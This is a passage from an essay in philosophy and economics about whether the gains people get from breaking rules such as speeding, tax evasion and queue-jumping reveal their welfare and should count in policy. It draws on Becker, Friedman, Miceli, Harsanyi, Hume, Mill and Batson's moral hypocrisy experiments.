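| Limited personal experience | Drives often, but rarely crashes | May never have had an audit |
| Marketing by third parties | Advertisements for fast cars | Promoters of tax schemes |
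| Consequences at different times | Saves time today, gets the fine later | Keeps money today, may pay a penalty years later |

Defaults can have a large effect on people's choices. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies where 25 to 43 percent of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up themselves. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent were in the plan. The employees' interests are very unlikely to have changed that much.

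Experience is probably the most important difference between the driver and the evader. People learn to return videos on time by paying late fees, but they learn much less from what happens to others. When employees of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing lost retirement savings invested in their employers' stock, workers at other firms barely reduced their own holdings of such stock. A taxpayer may be just as slow to learn from someone else's audit.

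A person's choice can also depend on when she makes it. Suppose evading tax raises a taxpayer's welfare by 4 units at the time and lowers it by an average of 6 units a year later. Suppose also that she gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Months before her return is due, both amounts are in the future, so she compares 2 with 3 and plans to be honest. On the day it is due, she compares 4 with 3 and cheats. Beshears and colleagues use a similar example, about an investment, to argue that such choices can't be a reliable guide to a person's interests. The taxpayer's two rankings conflict, and deciding which one counts requires a further value assumption.

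However, an evader doesn't always need accurate beliefs. In the earlier example with a 30 percent tax rate and a 60 percent penalty rate, hiding a dollar pays on average as long as the chance of detection is below 50 percent. If the true chance is 2 percent, an evader who believes it is 1 percent or 20 percent is still right that evasion pays, at least if the penalty is her only worry. A speeding driver who gains or loses a few cents has much less room for error. So the evader may know less than the driver and still judge better whether breaking the rule is good for her.

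### Correcting choices for error

An economist who knows about the time-saving bias could try to work out what the driver would have chosen without it. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification and find it in much of behavioural economics. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for instance, want to help people make the decisions they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin propose inferring a person's beliefs from his choices between gambles, comparing those beliefs with the actual odds, and then working out what the person would have chosen if his beliefs had been right.

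Beshears and colleagues describe a version called structural estimation. The economist builds a model of behaviour that includes people's mistakes, then states which parts of the model represent their real interests. In the driver's case, he might keep the value she places on a minute but replace her estimate of how many minutes she saves. This makes his assumptions explicit, but if the model is wrong, the results may be wrong too.

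Infante and colleagues object that the approach assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological flaws prevent her from acting on. In an experiment they cite, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, so the two answers seem inconsistent, but there is no obvious way to tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

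They also imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who is more likely to choose a food in a cafeteria if it is displayed prominently. If Joe had the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but was otherwise the same, it isn't clear why he would stop being influenced by where the cream cake was. He can want the cake more when it is in front of him without making any mistake in reasoning. If he would still be influenced, removing his errors wouldn't uncover a fixed preference about cake.

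Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are reasonable. Energy companies often sell the same product at different prices, and a customer who picks the more expensive tariff because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake. The time-saving bias resembles this case, because the number of minutes a driver saves doesn't depend on her point of view. If she is speeding to save time, she has no reason to want to get that number wrong.

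Other features of drivers' behaviour are more like the mug example. On the Autobahn, drivers responded about nine times as strongly to fuel prices above €2 a litre as to prices below it. They may have thought too little about fuel when it was cheap, or too much when it was expensive. An economist could tell which only if he already knew what their time was really worth to them, which is what he was trying to infer.

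An economist could correct the tax evader's false belief about audits, but her impatience is harder to correct. Beshears and colleagues report that people's savings choices imply that they discount the future by about 5 percent a year. Some philosophers and economists think the only good reason to discount future welfare is that we might die first, and a 40-year-old American in 1996 had a 0.22 percent chance of dying within a year. Suppose evading tax gains someone $850 now but brings a penalty in five years that will be as bad for her as losing $1,000 today. At 5 percent a year, she should count the penalty as $784, so evading is good for her. At 0.22 percent, she should count it as $989, so it isn't. More facts about audits wouldn't settle which rate to use.

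Fumagalli replies to Infante and colleagues that a theory of informed preferences doesn't need an inner rational agent. The theory sets standards of information and consistency for preferences, and economists can check whether a preference meets them without knowing what psychological process produced it. He points to Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's approach, in which one option is clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with irrelevant features of the situation, economists leave open which option is better unless they can show that she made a mistake. They may still be able to give a range. For example, a mug might be worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to a student.

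This answers the charge about inner agents well, though it means accepting that some questions about welfare have no definite answer. Fumagalli is less convincing when he argues that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. He supports this partly on the grounds that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people more of what matters for their welfare. Hausman and McPherson could agree, since we would expect the same if informed preferences were only good evidence of welfare.

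### Choices and other evidence of welfare

Sarch (2015) criticizes the evidential view in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, arguing that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare. This is difficult without an independent idea of what welfare is. We can check with a clock whether the driver was right about the minutes she would save, but we have no such simple way to check whether she was right that they were worth the risk.

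Hausman answers, as Hersch explains it, by relying on platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad for them. From these we can tell roughly when people are good judges of their own interests, without a full theory of welfare. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures just as well. Most people are also fairly good judges of how satisfied they are with their lives, for example, so surveys of life satisfaction should count as evidence too.

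The measures can disagree. In a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients' later preferences were almost unrelated to the procedure's length and depended much more on the worst pain and the pain at the end. Patients could therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if the pain eased towards the end. The shorter procedure would score better on a measure that added up their pain from moment to moment. Hersch argues that the evidential view gives no reason to prefer one measure to the other, so policymakers must adopt a theory of welfare, choose on practical grounds or stop trying to promote well-being.

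This undermines the idea that choices have special authority, but it doesn't make them worthless as evidence. For small trade-offs, they may be the most sensitive evidence we have. Hersch himself cites research in which finding a dime on a copy machine greatly increased people's reported satisfaction with their lives. If a dime can change survey answers that much, a survey is unlikely to detect whether someone benefits from saving a few minutes. A survey might be more useful for assessing the well-being of a tax evader who has spent years worrying about an audit, because her reports of her daily mood could reveal worry that her tax return doesn't.

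Some rule-breakers' choices are therefore better evidence of their welfare than others'. Suppose a driver pays for her own fuel, has a realistic idea of the risks and has seen on her navigation screen for months that driving at 80 instead of 70 saves her less than four minutes. If she still drives at 80, that is fairly good evidence that 80 is better for her than 70, at least while most other drivers go more slowly. Her speed would be much weaker evidence if she thought she was saving seven minutes. If a taxpayer hid income once on a promoter's advice, it would help to know whether she would do it again after learning the real chance of an audit.

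## Whether gains from breaking rules count in judging policy

Suppose a city is considering speed cameras that would cost $500 a day to run and prevent crashes that do $3,000 a day of harm to people other than the speeding drivers. The cameras would also stop the speeding, which is worth $4,000 a day to those drivers after subtracting the cost of extra fuel and the risk to themselves. The cameras would do $1,500 a day more harm than good if the city counts the drivers' loss in full, but $2,500 a day more good than harm if it ignores that loss because the drivers were breaking the law.

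Even if drivers are right about what speeding is worth to them, two officials could agree on every figure and still disagree about speed cameras because they differ over whether illegal gains should count. Economists have argued about this since Becker published his model of crime in 1968.

### Harm minus gain

Becker treated crime as one of many activities that harm other people, as pollution does. Suppose people commit O offences. The victims suffer harm H(O), and the offenders receive a gain whose value to society is G(O). The net damage is

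D(O) = H(O) − G(O)

The government should choose the level of enforcement that minimises this net damage plus the cost of catching and punishing people. As Becker noticed, this amounts to asking the rather strange question of how many offences a society should permit.

If enforcement costs nothing, the government should make each offender expect to lose exactly as much as his offence costs his victims. If an offence does $100 of harm, someone who would gain only $60 from it will hold back, but someone who would gain $140 will commit it, and on Becker's accounting society will be $40 better off.

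Friedman (1993), in *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?*, thinks counting the gains from breaking rules sounds plausible for speeding. He writes that we presumably don't confiscate speeders' cars in part because it might work too well, since we aren't sure we want everyone to obey the limit all the time. He adds that many legal scholars find the same reasoning bizarre when economists apply it to rape or murder.

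The accounting also gives an odd result when an offence only moves money from one person to another. A taxpayer who hides $1,000 of income at a tax rate of 30 percent gains $300, and the government loses $300, so the net damage is zero. Considering this problem for theft, Becker argued that competing thieves will put in time, equipment and risk worth about as much as what they steal, so the value of the stolen goods is a rough measure of the resources they waste. This argument is less convincing for a tax evader, who may only have to leave a box blank. An economist who counts her gain can find much harm only in indirect effects, such as the work that other people give up when tax rates rise to replace the missing money.

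### Illicit gains

Counting offenders' gains also gave Becker a reason to limit punishments, because deterring an offence is a loss if the offender would gain more from it than the victim would lose. If deterrence were always good, a government should keep raising fines, since raising them costs almost nothing.

Stigler (1974, reprinted from 1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that society attaches such value to offenders' gains. He asked what evidence there was that it values the utility someone gets from murder, rape or arson, and answered that "society has branded the utility derived from such activities as illicit." He allowed that an arsonist might warm the neighbouring houses, but thought such benefits too rare and too small to limit the size of punishments.

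Stigler explained moderate punishments differently. If a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000, so small crimes need small penalties to discourage large ones. Zealous enforcement also means more innocent people are convicted. These reasons could explain why governments let speeders keep their cars even if the time speeders save were worth nothing to society.

Stigler's objection is weaker for most rule-breaking than his examples suggest. Few people think a murderer's enjoyment should count in favour of murder, but it isn't obvious that society has branded a driver's wish to be on time as illicit.

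Lewin and Trumbull (1990), in *The social value of crime?*, applied the objection to crime in general. As Miceli (2021) explains in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, they rejected the idea that criminal law is a list of prices for doing harm. On their view, criminal law both reflects and shapes public morality. The disgrace of a conviction is part of the punishment, and it teaches people what they must not do. So when a society calls an act criminal, it has already judged that the act has no social value.

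This fits how most people think about burglary, where paying a fine doesn't buy the right to burgle. But many places treat ordinary speeding as a minor infraction, and someone who pushes into a queue usually breaks no law, so an argument from the word "criminal" may not apply to either. A speed limit could also reflect a different judgement, that driving faster is usually too dangerous even when we count the time it saves. The limit alone doesn't show which judgement lawmakers made.

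Someone can also deny that a burglar's loot has any social value and still think that his suffering in prison matters. Friedman describes a year in prison that is as bad for the prisoner as losing $10,000 and that costs the government another $10,000. He counts the total cost as $20,000. An economist who gave offenders no standing would count only the government's $10,000, and would therefore be too ready to use prison. Stigler comes close to this position in a passing remark about the cost of crime, where he equates society with the people who are not criminals.

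### Assuming the conclusion

Friedman counts costs and benefits to criminals like anyone else's. In a 2000 book that Miceli quotes, he explains the problem with first sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving: "Benefits to bad people don't count, so rules against bad people are automatically efficient." An economist who does this can't discover whether a law is worth having, because he has already assumed that gains from breaking it don't matter.

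For example, when the national speed limit in the United States was 55 mph, the average driver on rural interstates was already doing about 60. Suppose a state was assessing in 1987 whether to raise its limit to 65. If illegal gains don't count, the minutes a driver saved by doing 60 were worth nothing to society before the change and had their full value afterwards. The state couldn't decide how to treat those minutes without first deciding what the limit should be, which was what it was trying to find out.

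A defender of Lewin and Trumbull could reply that we should exclude illegal gains when we enforce a rule, but not when we choose one. A legislature would count drivers' time when it set the speed limit, and the police would then treat that decision as settled. This avoids the circle, and it explains why we might not want police officers to weigh each driver's reasons for being late. But the exclusion then depends on the legislature having weighed those gains fairly. If lawmakers never considered drivers' time, or set the limit in the wrong place, we can infer little about an act's social value from its being illegal.

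Even after a legislature has made a rule, courts count some gains from breaking it. Friedman mentions a lost, starving hunter who breaks into a locked cabin to telephone for help. Courts don't treat him like an ordinary trespasser. Lewin and Trumbull could say that necessity keeps his act from being a crime, but courts can decide that only by first comparing his gain with the damage to the cabin.

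### Who counts as the offender

In his objection, Friedman assumes that we know who the offenders are. Miceli argues that who counts as an offender depends on how the law first assigned rights. He uses an example from the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and eat the crops. Each steer does $15 of damage. The rancher makes $40 from his first steer, $30 from the second, $20 from the third and $10 from the fourth. The best herd size is three, because the fourth steer would destroy more than it earned.

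If the law prohibits crop damage and fines the rancher $15 for each steer that strays, he keeps three steers and commits three offences. If the law instead allows cattle to stray but prohibits farmers from killing them, with a fine equal to the steer's value to the rancher, the farmer kills the fourth steer because he saves $15 of crops and pays a $10 fine. He doesn't kill the third because the fine would be $20. The rancher again has three steers, but the farmer is the offender.

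If offenders' gains don't count, the two laws lead to very different policies. The best number of steers is zero when crop damage is the crime, because the rancher's profits don't count, and four when killing cattle is the crime, because the farmer's crops don't count. A herd of three makes the two men $45 better off in total than no cattle would, and a herd of four makes them $40 better off. Ignoring offenders' gains would therefore lead to a worse outcome than a herd of three under either law.

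When both men's interests count and enforcement is free, the total is the same whichever act the law prohibits. If it costs $3 to deal with each offence, the total is $36 when crop damage is the crime, because there are three offences, and $42 when killing cattle is the crime, because there is only one. Miceli concludes that efficiency offers a morally neutral way to decide what to criminalise.

Friedman is right that people who want to exclude offenders' gains need to explain why the law gave the right to one side and not the other. But his method is less neutral than he suggests. He defines the value of a benefit as the most that someone would pay for it, and rich people can usually pay more than poor people for the same number of minutes. Treating every dollar equally is a moral choice, though perhaps a reasonable one. Miceli picked the cattle example because it has no clear moral dimension,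 but most people don't believe that the right not to be murdered depends on whether enforcing it is cheaper than enforcing its opposite.

His point works better for rules about shared roads. A pedestrian who holds up a car breaks the law where jaywalking is banned, but where pedestrians have priority, the driver who won't stop is the one breaking it. People reasonably disagree about which law is better, and they would have trouble settling it if those who broke the current law had no standing.

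### When the offender could have paid

Curry and Doyle tried to dissolve the dispute in *Integrating Market Alternatives into the Economic Theory of Optimal Deterrence* (2016). Their earlier paper, *Social Welfare and the Benefits to Crime* (2012), attributed it to the standard model, which lets a potential criminal only commit a crime or do nothing. They added the option of getting the same thing by voluntary trade. A government that aims to maximise total utility, including criminals', then chooses the same policy as one that aims only to minimise the costs of crime.

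Friedman illustrates a similar point with the theft of a television. Suppose your television is worth $500 to you and $600 to me. If I buy it for $550, we are each $50 better off. If I steal it instead, I save $550 and you lose the $550 I would have paid you. These amounts cancel, and the theft adds only my time as a burglar and the cost of your locks and the police. So even an economist who counts my gain in full has no reason to prefer the theft.

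Curry and Doyle also use the legal alternative to explain why necessity can be a partial defence. The starving hunter couldn't have paid the cabin's owner to use the telephone, because the owner wasn't there.

Miceli replies that their model still counts criminals' gains, and that it seems not to apply to many of the acts that worried Stigler. An arsonist, for example, can't buy what he wants in a legal market. The model also seems a poor fit for many collective rules. Friedman imagines driving home after two glasses of beer. He saves a taxi fare but puts everyone else along the route at slightly greater risk, and he can't negotiate with all of them. A speeding driver has the same difficulty.

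A driver who illegally uses a bus lane is more like the thief if there is a toll lane beside it. She is mostly avoiding the toll, and whoever collects it loses that money. If there is no toll lane, she has no legal way to pay for a faster trip, and we still have to decide whether the time she saves counts.

### How much weight to give a gain

Economists can give a gain partial weight instead of counting it fully or ignoring it. Miceli mentions, for example, that Dharmapala and Garoupa gave reduced weight to the gains from hate crimes.

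Suppose 150 people are each considering an offence that would do $100 of harm. Their gains would be spread evenly from $0 to $150. The government can catch everyone at no cost, and nobody is morally reluctant to offend, so each person offends if his gain is larger than the fine. Paying the fine doesn't change the total, because the government receives what the offender pays.

Let w be the weight on offenders' gains. An offence with a gain of g is worth allowing if w × g is more than $100, so g must be more than $100/w. The government can allow exactly these offences by setting the fine at $100/w.

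| Weight on gains | Best fine | Offences at that fine | Social value of choosing a $100 fine instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 50 (one third) | $1,250 |
| 0.8 | $125 | 25 (one sixth) | $0 |
| Two thirds | $150 | None | −$833 |
| 0 | $150 or more | None | −$5,000 |

The last column assumes a fine of $100 in every row. The same 50 people offend, gaining $125 each on average and doing $5,000 of harm in total. At full weight, their gains are $6,250, so the offences produce a net benefit of $1,250. At a weight of 0.8, the weighted gains equal the harm, and at any lower weight the harm is larger.

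An economist who watched these people at every possible fine would see 50 offences at $100, 25 at $125 and none at $150. From this he could work out how much each person stood to gain. But he couldn't infer how much weight those gains should get, because he would see the same offences whether the right weight was 1, 0.8 or 0.

He couldn't infer it from the government's choices either. A fine of $125 for $100 of harm might mean that the government gives offenders' gains a weight of 0.8. Or it might mean that the government gives them full weight and spends $25 on dealing with each offence. Miceli shows that the best fine in that case equals the harm plus the cost of enforcement, a result he traces to Becker. Even if the economist could rule out the second explanation, he would learn only what weight the government uses, which may not be the weight it should use.

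The weight given to offenders' gains doesn't always affect the decision. In one of Friedman's examples, an offence costs its victim $1,000, and enforcement costs half the penalty for each offence. There are 100 offences a year when the penalty is $1,000 and 50 when it is $1,100. The higher penalty saves $22,500 in enforcement. It also deters 50 offences that were each worth about $50 more to the offender than they cost the victim, a loss of $2,500. Raising the penalty is therefore worth $20,000 if offenders' gains count in full and $72,500 if they don't count at all, so both sides of the debate should support it. With the city's speed cameras, by contrast, the decision changes at a weight of 0.625, so the officials have to argue about whether the drivers' gains deserve more weight than that.

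### Screening out some kinds of gain

One way to choose the weight is to look at what the gain consists of. In a 1985 article that Miceli quotes, the legal economist Steven Shavell observes that society seems to give little value to the enjoyment of a victim's suffering, but seems more willing to credit other benefits, such as reaching a destination on time.

This separates the speeding driver from the sadist, whom Stigler treats alike in his objection. It also separates the sadist from the thief, who wants the television and would be just as happy if its owner didn't miss it. People who think a thief's gain should count for nothing therefore need a further argument. Shavell also describes how society seems to treat these gains. To conclude that a government should do the same, we need another premise, such as that policy ought to follow society's judgement or that pleasure in someone else's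 pain is worthless.

The economist John Harsanyi defended a premise of the second kind in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Harsanyi was a utilitarian who believed that moral rules should make people as well off as possible in total. He measured how well off they were by the preferences they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. But he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if people would still have them under those conditions. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences because of general goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person could never oblige us to help him hurt another out of ill will. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality," because his malicious preferences are excluded.

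The exclusion is separate from Harsanyi's measure of how strongly people want things. He thought that willingness to take large risks was good evidence of a strong desire, and that strong desires deserved high priority. His example is a person who risks his life to escape from a despotic government that has barred him from university. A man who risks ten years in prison to take revenge on a rival may want revenge just as strongly. The risk each man takes is evidence of how strongly he wants something, but whether that desire should count depends on what he wants.

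Harsanyi recognised that he hadn't given a general rule for which interests to exclude. He described his exclusion as a special case of the philosopher Leonard Nelson's principle that we need to respect only legitimate interests. Nelson had given no clear test of which interests were legitimate, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

In their introduction, Sen and Williams discuss another possible line, between a person's preferences about himself and his preferences about other people. Ronald Dworkin calls these personal and external preferences. In their example, Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They suggest that we might give more weight to his preference about his own reading, even though it is weaker.

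In a 1986 essay, Robert Goodin gave this kind of screening its best-known name, the "laundering" of preferences. People can also launder their own preferences. Someone who has to defend a demand in public will often drop the parts they would be ashamed to voice.

### Whether the filters catch free riders

Fay, who keeps her $10 while her nine neighbours pay for the shared road, passes Harsanyi's test because she bears them no ill will and gets no pleasure from their loss. She just wants the money, so her preference is also personal in Dworkin's sense. The same is true of most people who speed, dodge taxes or drive in a bus lane.

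Harsanyi's filter may even exclude more of her neighbours' feelings than of her gains. Their lost road repairs would still count, but their anger at her might not, since he lists resentment among the preferences to leave out. An economist who followed Friedman and counted everything would have to include that anger, along with the disapproval of people who never use the road. Calabresi and Melamed, whose work on legal rights Miceli builds on, called such effects "moralisms."

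A test of public defence in the spirit of Goodin's essay would exclude Fay's wish for a special exemption but not her interest in the money. She could hardly stand up at a meeting and propose that everyone should pay except her. But she could say without embarrassment that $10 matters to her, and Gil could say that he hardly uses the road. The money is what an economist would enter in the calculation.

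In Fay's case, counting the money in full doesn't justify what she does. By not paying, she gains $7 and the others lose $27 in total, so the net damage by Becker's formula is $20. We can condemn her choice on policy grounds without denying that her gain is real or that it counts.

The difficult cases are those where a single violation does almost no harm. Harsanyi imagines 1,000 people who strongly favour a measure on the ballot and 800 who will vote against it. Voting is a slight nuisance. A supporter's vote changes the result only if exactly 800 other supporters turn out, which is very unlikely. If we assess his choice separately, his gain from staying at home will usually outweigh the expected harm. If all the supporters reason like this, hardly any of them vote and the measure fails.

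Harsanyi solves this by assessing one strategy for all the supporters together. Everyone voting is better than nobody voting, so they should all vote. An economist using Becker's formula can avoid the same mistake by estimating the harm from all the offences together, since a thousand small offences may do far more than a thousand times the harm of the first.

Harsanyi applies the same idea to exceptions. To decide whether a rule should allow one, we have to imagine that everyone knows about it, including the people who would change their behaviour as a result. Suppose a city announced that anyone who was late could use the bus lane. The lane would soon be as slow as the rest of the road, and the driver would lose the time savings that were worth $40 to her. She gains only while few others use the lane, so a rule that let everyone in her position use it could not provide that gain. An exception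 for ambulances would still work if everyone knew about it, because there are so few of them.

The minutes people save by speeding on an open road don't disappear in this way. If the limit rises and everyone drives faster, each driver still arrives earlier, so the gain belongs in the assessment along with the extra danger and pollution. Van Benthem counted drivers' saved time as a benefit when he assessed the higher limits in Oregon and Washington, and still found that they did more harm than good.

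## From what people weigh to what they ought to weigh

Suppose an observer spends a month in a post office where customers wait in one line and each takes two minutes to serve. Most people wait their turn, but some push in when it will save them more than ten minutes. He argues as follows:

1. People push into the queue when it saves them more than ten minutes.
2. So they value that much time above what the queue protects.
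3. So it is reasonable to value that much time above what the queue protects.
4. So people ought to weigh their time against the queue in this way.

The argument starts with a description of what people do and ends with a moral claim about everyone. The same steps would also produce a moral conclusion if applied to speeding or tax evasion.

Line 2 doesn't follow from line 1. Someone who pushes into a queue may just be confident that nobody will object. She also doesn't give up the orderly turns that the queue protects, because the others keep queuing. If she moves from the back of a queue of eleven to the front, she saves 20 minutes and delays ten people by two minutes each. At most, her choice shows how she weighs her 20 minutes against those delays and some angry looks.

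The word "reasonable" in line 3 could mean that pushing in gets her what she wants, or that she could justify it to the ten people behind her. Even if we accept line 2, it supports only the first meaning, and line 4 depends on the second.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained about arguments like this in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740. He said that writers on morality begin with claims about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not" in every sentence. He called the change "imperceptible" but thought it mattered a great deal, because the writers never explained how the new kind of claim could follow from the old. In the observer's argument, the change is easy to miss because it is a change in the meaning of the word "reasonable".

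Most philosophers read Hume as allowing facts about choices to bear on morality. To draw a moral conclusion from them, the observer also needs a bridge premise, and he has to defend it.

Some philosophers think that certain facts alone can imply an "ought". John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones promises to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that he ought to pay. Critics replied that the argument works only if we already accept that people ought to keep their promises. Even if Searle's argument succeeded, it wouldn't help the observer. Joining a queue is a little like promising to wait, so the argument would support a duty to wait more readily than a right to push in.

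John Stuart Mill made a similar move from fact to value in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. He concluded that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.

G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "visible" means "able to be seen," but "desirable" means "deserving to be desired," just as "detestable" means "deserving to be detested." If desiring a thing were enough to make it desirable, there could be no bad desires.

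Moore was right that "desirable" means "worth desiring", not "able to be desired", but Mill may not have confused the two. Mill had already said that claims about ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense, and he called desire only "evidence" that something is desirable. He may have meant only that if nobody wanted happiness for its own sake, nothing could persuade us that it was worth wanting.

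Even this more modest claim doesn't support line 4. The customer wants her 20 minutes, which is some evidence that they are good for her. But the people behind her want their minutes too, and her desire is no evidence that her minutes matter more than theirs. Mill himself thought that everyone's happiness should count equally.

Research on how children learn morality includes a psychological version of the gap. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models a child who watches adults and infers how much weight they give to the interests of relatives, friends and strangers. The child can't tell from this alone which weights to adopt. For that, she needs what the paper calls meta-values, principles about what values to hold. One is to share the values of the people she cares about. Another is to make her principles fit her feelings about particular people,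 so a child who grows fond of one outsider may come to value outsiders in general.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues included the second meta-value because copying other people would only average the weights a society already has. Copying alone couldn't explain how attitudes to race in some cultures changed so much over the past hundred years, or how attitudes to same-sex marriage changed within a few generations or even one. Their theory is about how people come to hold values, so it leaves open which values they ought to hold. But it suggests a problem with taking people's actual weights as the standard. If people ought to weigh things exactly as most of them do, no society could ever have had its weights wrong.

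### Adding up everyone's preferences

One possible bridge premise is that what matters morally is satisfying people's preferences. It is attractive because it respects people's own views of what is worth having and, in its usual form, counts everyone's preferences equally.

That equality is a problem for the observer. Suppose a minute is worth the same to everyone in the post office. The customer saves 20 minutes and the people she passes lose 20 minutes between them, so pushing in only moves time from them to her. If she also suffers embarrassment as bad for her as losing five minutes, the group as a whole ends up worse off by the equivalent of five minutes.

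Her choice shows that she doesn't count everyone equally. Let a be the weight that she gives to someone else's minute compared with her own. She pushes in when

20 − 20a − 5 > 0

or when a is less than 0.75. The premise requires a weight of 1, so it condemns the very trade-off that the observer wanted it to justify.

He could reply that minutes aren't worth the same to everyone. If she is about to miss a train, her 20 minutes might be worth $40 to her, while the other 20 minutes are worth $10 in total. Pushing in would then satisfy the stronger preferences. That's fair, but he can't learn the $10 figure by watching her. He also has to decide which preferences to count, since even Harsanyi, whose theory was about satisfying preferences, left out malicious ones. He can learn roughly what her time is worth to her from her choice, but the rest of the conclusion comes from the premise and from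 facts about other people.

### Rules that nearly everyone breaks

American traffic engineers have long set speed limits partly by measuring how fast people drive. A common guideline puts the limit near the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay below when the road is clear. The idea is that most drivers are fairly careful and can see the road, so a limit that most of them exceed is probably too low.

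This suggests a second bridge premise, that widespread violation is evidence that a rule is bad. For example, the average driver on rural interstates was breaking the 55 mph limit before most states raised it.

But people also widely break good rules when they can gain by it. Suppose that half of all rules are bad, and that people widely break 80 percent of the bad ones and 40 percent of the good ones. If we learn that people widely break a particular rule, the chance that it is bad rises from 50 to 67 percent. Now suppose the rule is like the one requiring the ten neighbours to pay for the road, where each gains by not paying. If people widely break 80 percent of rules of that kind, whether good or bad, learning that they widely break this one leaves the chance that it is bad at 50 percent.

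A defender of the premise can answer that we should look at what the rule-breakers know and who is harmed. Drivers can judge whether a bend is safe at 60, but they are poor judges of what their exhaust fumes do to people living nearby, and have little reason to care. So their speeds are better evidence about the bend than about the fumes. It would also help to know whether they want a higher limit for everyone or only want to exceed the present one themselves.

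With these limits, the premise is plausible, and what people do makes a real difference to the conclusion. But the number of people who break the rule matters much more than the size of the gain that tempts them. And the conclusion is only that officials should review the rule. They need some other standard, such as safety, to decide whether it is bad.

The premise helps the observer least in the usual case, where most people follow the rule. If 5 percent of customers push in and 95 percent wait, he can hardly count the 5 percent as evidence against the queue without counting the 95 percent as evidence for it.

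### Demanding what one doesn't do

A third bridge premise is that people who break a rule can't demand that others keep it. For example, a man who pushes into queues is obviously being unfair when he shouts at anyone who pushes in front of him. The premise is attractive partly because it holds him only to a standard he has applied himself. If he pushes in to save ten minutes, he can't complain when someone else does the same, though he might still complain about a person who does it to save only two minutes.

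However, he could become consistent by no longer complaining or by no longer pushing in, and consistency alone doesn't favour either. His complaint may also be correct even though he is a hypocrite, just as a burglar whose own house is burgled has still been wronged.

The best reply is that the premise concerns who may complain, and a person can lose the right to complain about something that is still wrong. This seems true, but the observer can conclude little from it. If one customer in 20 jumps the queue, the other 19 can still demand that everybody wait. At most, the observer has learned something about how the others may treat that one customer.

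He could conclude more if queue-jumpers sincerely approved of what they did. They would then be proposing ten minutes as a standard for anyone, and he could at least say that the standard was reasonable by their own values.

### Whether people approve of their own choices

*In a Very Different Voice*, by the psychologist Daniel Batson (1997), reported three small experiments on people who favour themselves, with 80 female undergraduates in all. Each student had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant. One task offered a chance of a prize, and the other was dull. The students didn't know that the second participant didn't exist.

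In the first experiment, nobody mentioned morality to the 20 students before they chose. Sixteen gave themselves the better task, but only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

In the second experiment, the instructions suggested flipping a coin as a fair method and let each student decide alone. Ten of the 20 students flipped the coin, and nine of them gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. With a fair coin and honest students, nine or more wins in ten flips would happen only about 1 percent of the time. About five of the ten who flipped probably lost, and about four of those must have ignored the result. In the third experiment, students could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were more likely to do so when that gave them the better one.

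Ignoring the coin is a small case of breaking a rule for personal gain. Batson called this motive moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In his experiments, students who had flipped the coin rated themselves as more moral than those who simply took the better task, although both groups ended up with that task equally often.

One innocent explanation is that the students hadn't decided beforehand what each side of the coin meant. *Moral Hypocrisy* reports later experiments in which Batson's group labelled the coin, and the results were still unfair. The results were fair when the experimenters made participants self-aware, so that they compared their conduct with their standards. But when the experimenters hadn't brought those standards to mind before the choice, self-aware participants changed their standards to fit what they had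 done, and they acted less morally.

In 2002 Batson and two colleagues tested other explanations. They found no support for the idea that students cheated because they weren't thinking about social standards, or that honest winners explained why students who flipped the coin rated themselves so highly.

Another group's paper, also called *Moral hypocrisy*, reports three studies in which 256 participants divided money between themselves and someone else. Participants were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing. This supports Batson's finding, though with a different task. A much larger project, *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, tested a different claim, that people more readily forgive wrongdoing by members of their own group, so it doesn't show whether the coin results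 would hold up in a large sample.

The coin results have appeared several times, but the original groups were very small and included only students at one university. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson wrote that he and his colleagues had found little evidence that people want to be moral for its own sake. That is hard to reconcile with the traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues, in which most participants gave up money to follow a pointless rule while nobody was watching. Hypocrisy and sincere rule-following both seem to be common.

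If queue-jumpers are like Batson's students, line 3 of the observer's argument fails even by the queue-jumpers' own standards. They value their 20 minutes enough to jump the queue, but they would tell him that waiting was the moral thing to do. He could rightly object that people may consider an act reasonable overall without considering it the most moral one, but line 4 is about what people morally ought to weigh.

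Some queue-jumpers will approve of what they did, but that isn't strong evidence either, because people sometimes adjust their standards to excuse themselves. The observer would learn more by asking them before they joined the queue.

### What we can expect of people

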